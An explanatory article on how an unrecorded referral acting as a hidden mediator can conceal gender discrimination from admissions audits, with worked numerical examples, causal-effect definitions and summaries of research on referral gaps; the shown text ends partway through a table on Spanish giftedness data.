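# Hidden mediators in admissions data: how unrecorded referrals can hide gender discrimination from an audit

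## Admissions decisions drawn as causal graphs

A gender audit of an admissions process tries to find out whether an applicant's gender affects the chance of a place, and by what route. Auditors mostly work from the admissions file, which holds grades, test scores, committee members' ratings and the final decisions. Some influences on a decision are never recorded there, such as a professor's phone call to a colleague on the committee or a donor's mention of a neighbour's son to the dean. Here, a referral means any such recommendation that reaches the people who decide, whoever makes it. If men get more referrals than women and nobody writes the referrals down, a university can favour men while its records look fair.

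In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university. Half of each group has high grades and the other half low grades. The admissions committee rates every applicant as strong or ordinary, and it rates half the women and half the men as strong. Its written rule doesn't mention gender, and no member takes gender into account. Yet the university admits 400 men and only 250 women.

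The explanation lies in the referrals. Professors put in a word for 40% of the men and 10% of the women, whatever their grades. An applicant's chance of a place depends on the rating and the referral, and the chances are the same for both genders:

| Committee's rating | Chance without a referral | Chance with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 60% |
| Strong | 30% | 80% |

Since each gender splits evenly between the two ratings, the average chance of admission is 20% for applicants without a referral and 70% for applicants with one. The overall admission rate is therefore 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% for men and 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25% for women.

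### Variables, arrows and paths

Five variables describe the admissions process: gender (G), the recorded grade (X), the referral (R), the committee's recorded rating (S) and the admission decision (Y). The auditor has data on all of them except R.

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The graph for the invented university has four arrows. Grades (X) influence the rating (S), which influences the decision (Y). Gender (G) influences whether a professor refers the applicant (R), which also influences the decision. The two chains, X → S → Y and G → R → Y, meet only at Y.

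Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are in its missing arrows. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules the influence out. The graph above has no arrow from G to Y, because the committee disregards gender, and none from G to X, because women and men arrive with the same grades. It also has no arrow from R to S, which assumes that the committee finishes its ratings before any professor calls. Someone who knows the admissions process could dispute each of these assumptions. If professors call before the ratings are finished, for example, the graph needs an arrow from R to S.

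A path from gender to admission is a chain of arrows leading from G to Y. A variable in the middle of the chain is a mediator, which means that gender influences it and it influences admission. R is a mediator, and it is hidden because the auditor's data don't include it. X and S are not mediators at this university, though X would be one if schools marked girls and boys differently.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without either influencing the other. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of an employer suspected of political bias. Suppose richer candidates tend to be more conservative and also attend more reputable institutions. An employer who favors those institutions will then hire conservatives more often, even without considering politics. Hardly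 anything that affects admission also determines an applicant's gender, so in admissions a confounder is more likely to distort the link between referral and admission. For example, a talent for research that grades miss may prompt a professor to refer an applicant and also impress the committee. A comparison of applicants with and without referrals would then overstate the referral's effect by including some of the talent's.

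### Holding a variable fixed

Suppose the university successfully bans referrals, so R is "none" for everybody. Fixing a mediator by intervention blocks every path that runs through it, so gender no longer affects admission along the path G → R → Y. Men and women then both have a 20% chance of admission.

Fixing a variable that is not on the path has no such effect. Among applicants rated strong, the university admits 50% of the men and 35% of the women. Among those rated ordinary, it admits 30% of the men and 15% of the women. The gap is 15 points at either rating, the same as the overall gap, because neither X nor S lies between G and R or between R and Y.

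An auditor working from recorded data cannot intervene and can only compare people who happen to have equal values, which is a weaker operation. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, warns that adjusting for a mediator does not physically disable the paths through it. Adjustment only matches people with the same value, and the matching can create new correlations. In Pearl's running example, a teaching programme raises exam scores partly by getting students to do more homework. If two students did equal homework but only one was in the programme, the other studied without the programme's encouragement and so was probably more able or motivated to begin with. Comparing students who did equal homework therefore makes the programme look worse than it is. No statistical test on the same data will reveal the problem; an analyst has to know or suspect that ability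 affects both homework and scores.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of gender on admission is its effect through all paths. The indirect effect is the part that passes through a named mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. With R as the named mediator, the invented university has a total effect of 15 points, an indirect effect of 15 points and a direct effect of zero.

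A direct effect is the effect by every route that doesn't pass through a named mediator. An auditor who doesn't know about the referrals can name only X and S, so the direct effect they calculate, 15 points, correctly includes any effect that passes through the referrals.

Exact definitions need potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take under conditions that may differ from the actual ones. Here m stands for man and w for woman, and Y is 1 for a place and 0 for a rejection, so its average, E[Y], is an admission rate. Y(m) is the decision an applicant would get as a man, and R(m) is the referral the same applicant would get as a man. Y(m, r) is the decision the applicant would get as a man with the referral set to r. Y(m, R(w)) is the decision if the committee treated the applicant as a man but the applicant had the referral they would have got as a woman.

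Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two definitions of a direct effect. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing gender while the mediator is set to the same value for everyone. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing gender only as the committee sees it, while each person's mediator keeps the value it would have had under one gender, here if the person were a woman. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. But the drug has a controlled direct effect when the aspirin is set to a positive dose.

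At the invented university the two definitions agree. They come apart if the committee takes a professor's word more seriously when it concerns a man. Suppose a referral still adds 50 percentage points to a man's chance but only 30 to a woman's. The women's admission rate falls to 23%, and the effects, in percentage points, become those in the last column:

| Effect of changing woman to man | Definition | Referrals count equally | Referrals count more for men |
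|---|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(m)] − E[Y(w)] | 15 | 17 |
| Controlled direct, nobody referred | E[Y(m, none)] − E[Y(w, none)] | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled direct, everybody referred | E[Y(m, referral)] − E[Y(w, referral)] | 0 | 20 |
| Natural direct | E[Y(m, R(w))] − E[Y(w, R(w))] | 0 | 2 |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(w, R(m))] − E[Y(w, R(w))] | 15 | 9 |

The natural direct and indirect effects correspond to two reforms. If the committee began to weigh women's referrals as it weighs men's, the women's rate would rise by 2 points, from 23% to 25%. If professors instead referred women as often as men, but the committee went on discounting women's referrals, the rate would rise by 9 points, to 32%. These gains add up to 11 points, but making both reforms would close the whole 17-point gap. The other 6 points come from combining the reforms, since women would then have referrals that are both more frequent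 and more valuable. In general, as Pearl shows, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from man to woman, which here gives 2 − (−15) = 17. Simply adding the natural direct and indirect effects gives the total in linear models, where one influence does not alter the strength of another.

The indirect effect has no controlled version because fixing R blocks the path through R, but fixing a variable cannot block the direct arrow from G to Y. Natural effects depend on the referral a particular woman would have had as a man, which nobody ever observes alongside the referral she did have. Some statisticians deny that gender can be a cause at all, because no experiment could assign it. The usual reply is to study gender as the professor or the committee perceives it, which an experimenter can at least vary in written materials.

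Pearl ties the natural direct effect to a 1996 ruling by a US federal appeals court, which said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another sex and everything else had been the same. If "everything else" includes the referrals, the invented university passes this test. Whether it should pass depends on whether the path through the referrals counts as unfair, which is a matter of judgement and can't be derived from a formula.

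### The checks an auditor can run on the file

A recorded-feature audit is one that uses only the variables in the admissions file. It usually consists of some selection from four checks.

One check is for balance, meaning whether women and men have similar grades and ratings. At the invented university, women's grades and ratings match men's exactly. This result is evidence only about the arrows from G to X and from G to S.

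Another way to audit decisions is to change the gender entry and see whether the decision changes. This suits software, which an auditor can run again with altered inputs. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a procedure of this type, which works on features that stand in for a protected trait and could apply to admissions too. Its stated limits include "Model based, not causal", meaning that the auditor learns how much weight the scorer puts on its inputs but not how those inputs got their values. The invented committee's written rule passes this test because it has no gender entry. If an auditor lacked the rule and fitted a statistical model to past decisions, with G, X and S as inputs, changing the gender entry would move the predicted chance of admission by 15 points, because G would be standing in for the missing R.

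The most common check is to compare overall admission rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a warning sign when it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate of 25% is 62.5% of the men's 40%, so the university fails this check. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) describes such comparisons as useful early indicators that don't explain the mechanism. The mechanism matters in US employment law because an employer may defend a disparity that arises from job-related criteria. To trace it in résumé-screening software, Yu, Park and Moon had to construct 60,800 résumés from population statistics, because real collections seldom record applicants' demographic traits.

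The remaining check is the conditional gap, the difference in admission rates between men and women who have the same recorded features. It needs more recorded data than the other checks. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, could not compute a similar measure because the data had no variables for qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of the records lacked gender. For data that include such features, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents a more refined test, CONDOR, designed for rankings whose formula is secret. It subtracts the parts of the ranking and the protected trait that the recorded features predict, then measures how strongly the remainders are associated. Ferrara uses the result to distinguish direct from indirect influence. At the invented university, the committee never looked at gender,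 but the conditional gap is 15 points at every combination of grade and rating, so an auditor who interpreted it the same way would report that gender directly influenced admissions.

So the university passes the tests of balance and of the gender entry, and fails those of overall rates and of the conditional gap. These results do not conflict, because they concern different arrows, but the graph is needed to see which ones. It is also needed for the formulas that turn recorded data into effects. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) compute the natural direct effect as a weighted average of conditional gaps, once the analyst has sorted the columns into confounders and mediators. They use US census data to estimate how much more likely women are than men to have a low income. With education as the confounder and working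 hours as the mediator, the raw gap is about 19 points and the direct effect is about 16. With family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the raw gap is about 17 points and the total effect of gender is about half a point.

The second sorting is hard to defend because the relationship column holds values such as "husband" and "wife", which follow from gender rather than cause it. Even the first is questionable, since Plečko and Bareinboim, whose framework the calculation uses, give educational level as an example of a mediator. The numbers alone do not show which sorting is right.

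Plečko and Bareinboim also construct a case, inspired by the 1973 admissions data of the University of California, Berkeley, in which the raw gap does not show which causal path produced it. In one version, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants while the others admit 10%, and gender has no further effect. In the other, departments make no difference and the university adds 14 percentage points to every man's chance of admission. Men's admission rate is 14 points higher in both versions. An auditor could tell them apart by comparing men and women within each department, where the gap would be zero in the first version and 14 points in the second. This comparison requires a record of each applicant's department. Because the file does not record referrals, a conditional gap of 15 points could come either from a committee that marks women down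 or from one that acts on professors' referrals.

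## Four ways an unrecorded referral can leave the data looking balanced

A conditional gap at least gives an auditor reason to suspect that something outside the file is affecting admissions. Whether the gap appears depends on where the referrals enter the process, and small changes to the invented university are enough to remove it.

Suppose the committee gives up its ratings and decides on grades and referrals alone. As before, half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women have high grades, and professors refer 40% of the men and 10% of the women at either grade. Every applicant starts with a 10% chance of a place. High grades add 30 percentage points and a referral adds 40. If X is 1 for high grades and 0 for low, and R is 1 for a referral and 0 for none, the chance of admission is

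P(Y = 1 | X, R) = 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.4R.

Gender does not appear in the formula, but it affects the result because it affects R:

| Grades | Chance without a referral | Chance with a referral | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| High | 40% | 80% | 56% | 44% |
| All applicants | 25% | 65% | 41% | 29% |

At either grade the gap is 12 points, which is the 30-point difference in referral rates multiplied by the 0.4 that a referral adds.

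### Checks on the inputs alone

An auditor who looks only at the decision's inputs will find nothing wrong here. Grades are balanced, and changing the gender entry changes no decision because the professor's call stays the same. As before, neither check tests the arrow from G to R.

The procedure in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* also alters entries that are proxies for a protected trait, but it can alter only what the file records. At the invented university, the best proxy for being a man is a referral, since 400 of the 500 referred applicants are men, but the file doesn't record referrals.

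Changing one entry in a record to see whether the prediction changes can mislead even when the file contains the variable responsible. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, call this check the naive situation test, after experiments in which matched pairs of people apply for the same job. In their example, a company's model predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. All six employees have the same education, and the model predicts a salary above 50,000 for those in suburb A and a lower one for those in suburb B. Changing an employee's race entry alters no prediction, but two of the three white employees get the higher prediction and only one of the three black employees does, because more of the white employees live in suburb A.

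Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to suburb being a collider, a common effect of race and salary. Holding a collider fixed creates a misleading correlation between its causes. This explanation fits actual salaries, which influence where people can afford to live. But suburb is an input to the model's predictions, so it acts as a mediator there, and the test misses the disparity because it holds that mediator fixed.

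The conditional gap reveals the problem at the invented university, because a 12-point difference would almost never arise by chance with 500 people of each gender at each grade. Like the earlier 15-point difference, it does not reveal the cause. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) sets out when such a comparison measures a decision maker's response to a person's race or gender. Among cases with the same recorded features, the perceived race or gender must be unrelated to the decisions that the case would receive under either perception. In the paper's example of a failure, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst doesn't have. If white suspects' cases include such statements more often, the comparison attributes the statements' influence to race. An unrecorded referral distorts the comparison in the same way.

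*Applied and Filtered*, which uses real data, has a similar limitation. Its audit of an employment agency found disparities at several stages but could not separate the contributions of the candidate pool, the platform and the staff. The paper therefore presents the disparities as differences in outcomes and possible risks rather than as effects of any one component.

A university faced with a 12-point gap might answer that the file lacks some legitimate factor that would explain it. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) advises American judges that raising this possibility is normally not enough. It cites *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), in which an appeals court expected an employer to show that each missing variable was relevant and would weaken the finding of a disparity. The invented university could meet that standard only with evidence about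 the referrals, which would also show that professors refer men four times as often as women.

### A recorded rating that already includes the referral

Suppose the committee again rates applicants, but only after the professors call. Whatever their grades, referred applicants have an 80% chance of a strong rating, and other applicants have a 40% chance. The committee then admits 70% of applicants rated strong and 10% of those rated ordinary, without considering grades or calls any further. The path from gender to admission is now G → R → S → Y.

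| Committee's rating | Men | Men admitted | Women | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 560 | 392 (70%) | 440 | 308 (70%) |
| Ordinary | 440 | 44 (10%) | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 436 (43.6%) | 1,000 | 364 (36.4%) |

Men and women with the same rating have the same chance of admission, and also matching them on grades doesn't change this, so the conditional gap is zero. The overall gap of 7.2 percentage points is the product of three numbers: the difference in referral rates (0.3), the amount a referral adds to the chance of a strong rating (0.4), and the amount a strong rating adds to the chance of admission (0.6). The admission rates also pass the four-fifths rule, because the women's rate is 83% of the men's. Without referrals, the university would admit 34% of each gender.

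A zero gap at equal ratings correctly shows that the committee treats equally rated applicants alike, but not how they got their ratings. An auditor who ignored the rating and compared applicants with equal grades would find the 7.2-point gap. An auditor who treated the rating itself as a decision would find that 56% of men and 44% of women were rated strong, but could not tell why from the file.

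Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this error included-variable bias. Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst leaves out a factor that matters to the decision and differs between groups, while included-variable bias arises when the analyst holds fixed something that carries the discrimination. They take an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres about *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 US Supreme Court case on an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance. Comparing people with equal education would have shrunk the measured racial gap, because the diploma rule produced it. The same would happen when comparing applicants with equal test scores if someone had altered the scores before they reached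 the file, as officials at Tokyo Medical University did to women's disadvantage.

#### When it is right to hold a rating fixed

Leaving out every rating can also mislead an auditor. A rating may measure real differences in ability, and without it the auditor could report discrimination where there is none. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) makes the choice explicit by calling a variable "resolving" if its influence on the decision is acceptable even though the protected trait affects it. Discrimination is unresolved if any causal path leads from the trait to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In the paper's Berkeley example, the resolving variable is the applicant's choice of department.

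Binkyte and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining variables from proxies, and add that one explaining variable anywhere in a longer path makes the whole path acceptable. Under that rule, an auditor who accepted the rating as a fair measure of merit would also have to accept the professors' referrals in G → R → S → Y. This seems too generous when the referral itself raises the rating. An auditor who doesn't know about the referrals also has little reason to question the rating's label as an explaining variable.

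American courts have faced the same choice with performance ratings and job ranks, and the cases that the National Academies list went different ways. In *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), a court approved the exclusion of two variables that gender bias might have "tainted". In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1988), a court allowed an analysis to hold academic rank fixed after the university showed that it did not discriminate in initial placement or promotion. In *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996), one judge thought that a pay analysis without performance factors was too incomplete to admit as evidence, another thought that the analysis was right to exclude them, and the court as a whole treated the matter as a question of fact. The reasoning in *Ottaviani* comes closest to what the causal graph requires, because it involves testing the arrows into a variable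 before holding that variable fixed.

A dispute over Harvard's admissions centered on such a rating, though it concerned race. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) used data from the lawsuit to estimate that a typical Asian American applicant's average chance of admission would rise by 19%, or about 1 percentage point, if Harvard treated the applicant as white. They argue that part of this penalty comes through the personal rating, a score that admissions officers give. Adding the rating to the comparison cuts the estimated penalty by less than half, so in their model, unlike at the invented university, the rating hides only part of the gap. Arcidiacono was the plaintiff's expert. On the other side, *Amicus Brief Economics Professors* (2022) defends including the rating as methodologically justified and argues that its critics misconstrue the trial record.

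#### What later performance can reveal

An auditor can check a suspect rating by looking at how admitted students perform afterwards. Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women who apply to the invented university are able enough to do well in the course, and ability is equally common among those with and without referrals. Without a referral, the committee rates all the able applicants strong and nobody else. With one, it still rates all the able applicants strong, but also two thirds of the others, so 80% of referred applicants are rated strong, as in the example. The university then admits 280 able men and 280 able women. Because it admits 436 men and only 364 women in total, 64% of the men it admits do well, compared with 77% of the women.

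*Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 29,809 management-track employees of a large American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Women received higher performance ratings than men but substantially lower ratings for "potential", and the difference in potential ratings accounted for about half of the gender gap in promotions. The women later outperformed their male colleagues, both on average and among those close to the threshold for promotion. An audit that compared promotion rates among employees with equal potential ratings would therefore have missed about half of the gap, even though the ratings did not predict performance accurately.

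The comparison at the line for promotion matters because averages can mislead. Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that lends to anyone at least 90% likely to repay. If white applicants who qualify have a 95% chance of repaying and black applicants who qualify have a 99% chance, black borrowers repay more often even though the bank applies one standard to everyone. To avoid this problem, they estimate each person's likely outcome from all the available information and compare groups at equal estimates. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. Among people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the racial disparities in searches were substantially larger than in a standard comparison that held every recorded variable fixed.

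Their method suits decisions with a clearly measurable aim, such as finding weapons. A university has several aims and sees academic results only for the students it admits. If professors refer students whose research they have seen and admired, a strong rating after a referral may be deserved.

### Differences that cancel out

The committee that bases its decisions on grades and referrals can admit men and women at equal overall rates if only the women's grades change. If 900 of the 1,000 women have high grades, instead of 500, the university admits 44% of those 900 and 14% of the other 100, which makes 396 + 14 = 410 women. It also admits 410 men, so both overall rates are 41%, but at each grade level a woman's chance of admission is still 12 percentage points lower than a man's.

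The women's better grades cancel out the men's extra referrals. Without any referrals, the university would admit 37% of the women and 25% of the men. An audit that compares only overall rates would miss the difference, but the conditional gap reveals it. In Berkeley's 1973 figures, by contrast, the overall rates differed by about 10 points, but the gap largely disappeared within departments.

According to the National Academies' manual, a missing variable can conceal a causal effect, so the absence of a correlation does not rule one out. Sometimes knowledge from outside the data is enough to tell which way the error goes. In the National Academies' example, an employer pays men more than women with the same experience. There are no data on skill, but the women are known to be more skilled on average, so the measured pay gap is probably an underestimate. Similarly, if the invented university's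 file lacked grades, an auditor who knew that the women had much better grades would have reason to suspect the equal admission rates.

A second hidden path can also conceal the conditional gap. Suppose again that half of each gender has high grades, and that 60% of the women at each grade level attended an informal summer school at the university, which no man attended. Nobody records attendance, but committee members remember the women they met there, which adds 20 percentage points to an attendee's chance of admission. On average, women gain 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The university then admits 56% of each gender at high grades and 26% at low grades. The balance check, the gender entry, the overall rates and the conditional gap all give clean results.

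Both influences still affect admissions. If the university banned referrals and kept the summer school, it would admit 37% of the women and 25% of the men. The influences also substantially change individual applicants' chances. A woman with high grades who has neither a referral nor a summer-school acquaintance on the committee has a 40% chance of admission, compared with 80% for a referred man with the same grades.

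Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, unless a university adjusts its outreach until men's and women's admission rates match. But approximate cancellation can also hide discrimination from an audit. If the summer school reached 45% of the women, a 3-point gap would remain, and with 1,000 applicants of each gender the auditor could not reliably tell it from chance.

Opposite effects can also cancel inside a single path. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which sex directly affects every decision but no comparison of rates detects it. A random half of the applicants have an unrecorded trait. One department admits men who have the trait and women who lack it, and the other does the opposite. Every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had been of the other sex and applied to the same department. Yet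 each department admits half of its men and half of its women. The case is artificial, but it shows that a gap of zero between average admission rates does not rule out an effect of sex on individual decisions.

Averaging over departments can also hide bias. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the natural direct effect for the whole university can be zero if one department favours men and another favours women. Comparing men and women within each department would reveal both biases, unless a hidden influence cancelled them there too.

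### A file that holds only referred applicants

A few firms consider only people their own employees refer. Suppose the invented university likewise opens a file only on people a professor refers. Assume all 2,000 people have high grades, so that grades play no role. Professors refer 40% of the men and 10% of the women, as before, so the university has files on 400 men and 100 women. The committee admits half of each group.

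The file then shows no sign of a problem. Men's and women's grades match, the gender entry has no influence on admission, and the admission rate is 50% for both genders. But the 600 men and 900 women whom no professor mentioned left no record. Among all the equally qualified people, 20% of men (200 of 1,000) get a place, compared with 5% of women (50 of 1,000).

The referral is still a mediator here, but everyone in the file was referred. Any analysis of the file therefore holds R fixed at "referral", which removes the path through R from the comparison. No statistical adjustment can restore that path without information about the people outside the file. An auditor who knew the makeup of the pool would at least notice that a pool with equal numbers of men and women had produced a file that is 80% male.

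The equal rates in the invented file do correctly show that the committee treats referred men and women alike, but they cannot show how the professors chose them. The same separation applies to other pairs of decisions, such as a police officer's to arrest and a prosecutor's to charge. Records of arrested people can show whether prosecutors discriminate, even if the police did, provided that the records account for whatever else the prosecutors relied on. Gaebler and colleagues measure the effect of race from the moment the prosecutor forms an impression of it, when the arrest has already happened and can be treated like any other fact of the case. In admissions, the professor's referral corresponds to the arrest and the committee's decision to the charge.

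*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) is less optimistic about even the narrower question. If officers stop white people only for more serious behaviour, the white people in police records will on average pose a greater threat than the minorities in those records. Equal use of force against the two groups would then be a sign of discrimination.

The same thing can happen with referrals. Suppose 250 of the men and 250 of the women are exceptional in ways that grades don't measure. Professors refer 400 men without regard to this, so 100 of those men are exceptional, but the 100 women they refer are all exceptional. The committee recognises exceptional applicants and admits 80% of the exceptional men, 40% of the other men and 50% of the women. The file still shows 200 of 400 men and 50 of 100 women admitted. Yet a referred exceptional woman's chance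 of admission is 30 percentage points lower than that of a referred exceptional man, so both the professors and the committee discriminate.

The disagreement is largely about what the records contain. If the file noted which applicants were exceptional, a comparison at equal quality would show the 30-point difference, as Gaebler and colleagues would expect. If that information is missing, the warning from Knox and colleagues applies. Missing information seems especially likely in a referral system, because professors often refer people for qualities that a form has no space for.

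When Knox and colleagues corrected for selection in New York City's police records from 2003 to 2013, the estimated number of handcuffings of black and Hispanic civilians due to racial bias rose from about 10,000 to about 56,000. The estimated share of uses of force against these groups that was discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. They caution that the corrected figures rely on assumptions that are hard to verify, particularly about how many of the stops were discriminatory.

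Gonçalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, use differences in how readily individual officers make arrests to infer who was at risk of arrest, including people missing from the data. They find that in Chicago and Seattle, Black civilians make up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of potential arrestees, and that correcting for this doubles the measured racial disparity in the use of force. A similar study of referrals would need professors who differ widely in how readily they refer people, and a record of which professor referred whom.

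Selection can also produce a gap where no discrimination exists. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an analyst who studies hiring using labour union records. In their example, liberals tend to join unions whether or not they are hired, while many conservatives are in the records only because they were hired and then joined at work. The conservatives in the records therefore have a higher hiring rate than the liberals, even if employers ignore politics.

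### Which checks pass

The table shows the results of the four checks for each version of the invented university. The check of overall rates uses the four-fifths rule, and a version passes each of the other checks if that check finds no difference.

| Version of the admissions process | Balance of recorded features | Changing the gender entry | Overall admission rates, men and women | Conditional gap |
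|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee decides on grades and unrecorded referrals | Passes | Passes | Fails: 41% and 29% | Fails: 12 points |
| Referral raises the recorded rating | Passes for grades; fails for ratings (56% of men and 44% of women rated strong) | Passes | Passes: 43.6% and 36.4% | Passes: 0 points at equal ratings |
| Women's better grades offset men's referrals | Fails: 50% of men and 90% of women have high grades | Passes | Passes: 41% and 41% | Fails: 12 points |
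| A second hidden path offsets men's referrals | Passes | Passes | Passes: 41% and 41% | Passes: 0 points |
| Only referred people enter the file | Passes | Passes | Passes: 50% and 50% in the file (20% and 5% of all qualified people) | Passes: 0 points |

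## Evidence that men and women are referred at different rates

Professors at the invented university refer 40% of the men and 10% of the women. When nobody records real referrals, it is hard to tell whether they differ in this way. Researchers have studied related settings instead, by testing every child in a school district to see whom parents and teachers had failed to refer, or by sending professors identical requests under men's and women's names. The gender gaps they found are mostly small or uncertain, and far smaller than four to one.

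### A Florida school district that tested every child

The most direct evidence concerns entry to classes for gifted children. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) studied a large Florida school district where a child was normally considered only if a parent or teacher referred them. A district psychologist then gave the child an IQ test, unless the parents paid for a private one. State law required a score of at least 130, or 116 for children from low-income families and children still learning English. The process resembled the version of the invented university that opens a file only on people a professor refers.

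In spring 2005 the district began giving every second grader a nonverbal reasoning test that took less than an hour. Children who scored above a threshold became eligible for the IQ test, even if no one had referred them. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ requirements stayed the same, so any additional children who qualified were ones the referral system had missed.

Card and Giuliano compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it, 78,065 third graders in all. The share in the gifted programme rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. The increase was 1.5 percentage points after adjusting for the existing upward trend. In similar schools elsewhere in Florida, the share hardly changed. The district ran short of money and suspended the test in 2010, and by 2011 the share was back at its old level. This reversal makes it unlikely that the share had risen simply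 because parents and teachers had become more aware of the programme.

Girls made up 48% of all third graders but 45% of the gifted pupils before the change. Among the newly identified pupils, Card and Giuliano estimate, 56% were girls. That is 11 points more than under referrals alone, but the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to throw an estimate off, is 13 points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −14 to +36 points. The paper's summary nevertheless lists girls among the groups that parents and teachers "systematically" under-referred. The evidence is much firmer for poor and Hispanic children:

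| Group | Share of gifted pupils before the test | Share of newly identified pupils | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 45% | 56% | 11 (13) |
| Low-income pupils and English learners | 21% | 79% | 59 (16) |
| Hispanic pupils | 16% | 46% | 30 (11) |
| Black pupils | 12% | 23% | 12 (10) |
| White pupils | 61% | 8% | −53 (15) |

(Some differences don't match the rounded shares exactly.)

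The estimate for girls also depends on the adjustment for trend, which is based on only four year groups. In the unadjusted figures, gifted girls were 0.45 × 3.3% = 1.5% of all pupils before the change and 0.47 × 5.5% = 2.6% after it. They account for 1.1 points of the total rise of 2.2 points, so about half of the newly identified pupils were girls, close to their share of the school population.

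Even at face value, the 56% figure implies a modest difference in referral. After the change, 5.5% of pupils were in the programme: about 4% who would have got in anyway and 1.5% who got in because of the test. If girls were 45% of the first group and 56% of the second, parents and teachers would have found about 68% of the qualifying girls and 77% of the qualifying boys without the test. The difference is larger at the invented university, where women are 20% of the people professors refer and 60% of the equally qualified people they overlook (900 of 1,500).

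In an earlier version of the study, *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students* (2015), Card and Giuliano followed 3,362 disadvantaged pupils who had scored above the threshold on the reasoning test. About a quarter of them never took the IQ test, partly because teachers were still supposed to fill in a checklist before sending a child on. Girls were 1.5 percentage points more likely than boys to take it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So teachers showed no sign of holding girls back once they had the reasoning scores. It is unknown whether they did so before the reasoning test was introduced, because earlier year groups never took it.

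#### What universal testing can and cannot detect

Testing everyone provides measurements of the people nobody referred, which an ordinary admissions file lacks. An auditor can then compare the people who were referred with those who met the same standard but were overlooked. According to *Universal Screening for Gifted Education* (Shen, Baker and colleagues, 2025), Card and Giuliano's study is the only quasi-experimental one to have directly examined the effects of universal screening. It covers one district, whose strict IQ thresholds and lower bar for disadvantaged children may have made the programme unusually effective.

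Comparing referrals with test scores has a limitation, because a teacher may refer a child for creativity or persistence, which a reasoning test doesn't measure, and may have a good reason to pass over a child with a high score. Card and Giuliano offer some evidence against this concern. Disadvantaged pupils whom referrals had missed had about the same average IQ as those identified through referrals, although their school achievement was lower. In schools where about three quarters of the gifted pupils were newly identified, the gifted pupils' scores improved slightly more between third and fourth grade than those of earlier gifted pupils.

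Teachers' judgements can also miss many able children without favouring either gender. In NCRGE's *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, fewer than a third of the pupils in the top 10% on a test of cognitive ability were also in the top 10% of their teachers' ratings. That figure isn't broken down by gender, and if teachers overlooked girls and boys equally often, there would be no arrow from gender to referral. A university that wanted to use the method would have to find out how many good applicants its professors overlook and whether those applicants are disproportionately women.

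### Girls in Spain, and what a place is worth

The gender gap looks larger in Spain, where teachers and parents likewise pick out children for assessment. *Detection of High Abilities* (Aperribai, Rodríguez-Naveiras and colleagues, 2026) uses official figures for the 2020–21 school year, which show that schools had identified 0.36% of girls and 0.63% of boys as having high ability. Boys had the higher rate in 18 of the 19 regions and autonomous cities. The exception, Ceuta, had only 31 identified pupils.

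The researchers then gave an intelligence test to 1,216 pupils aged 12 to 16 at 14 schools in the Canary Islands, and counted everyone with an IQ of at least 120:

| Pupils in the first three years of secondary school, Canary Islands | Girls | Boys | Girls' rate as a share of boys' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officially identified | 0.89% (293 of 32,870) | 1.44% (507 of 35,252) | 62% |
| IQ of 120 or more in the tested sample | 8.10% (50 of 617) | 10.35% (62 of 599) | 78% |

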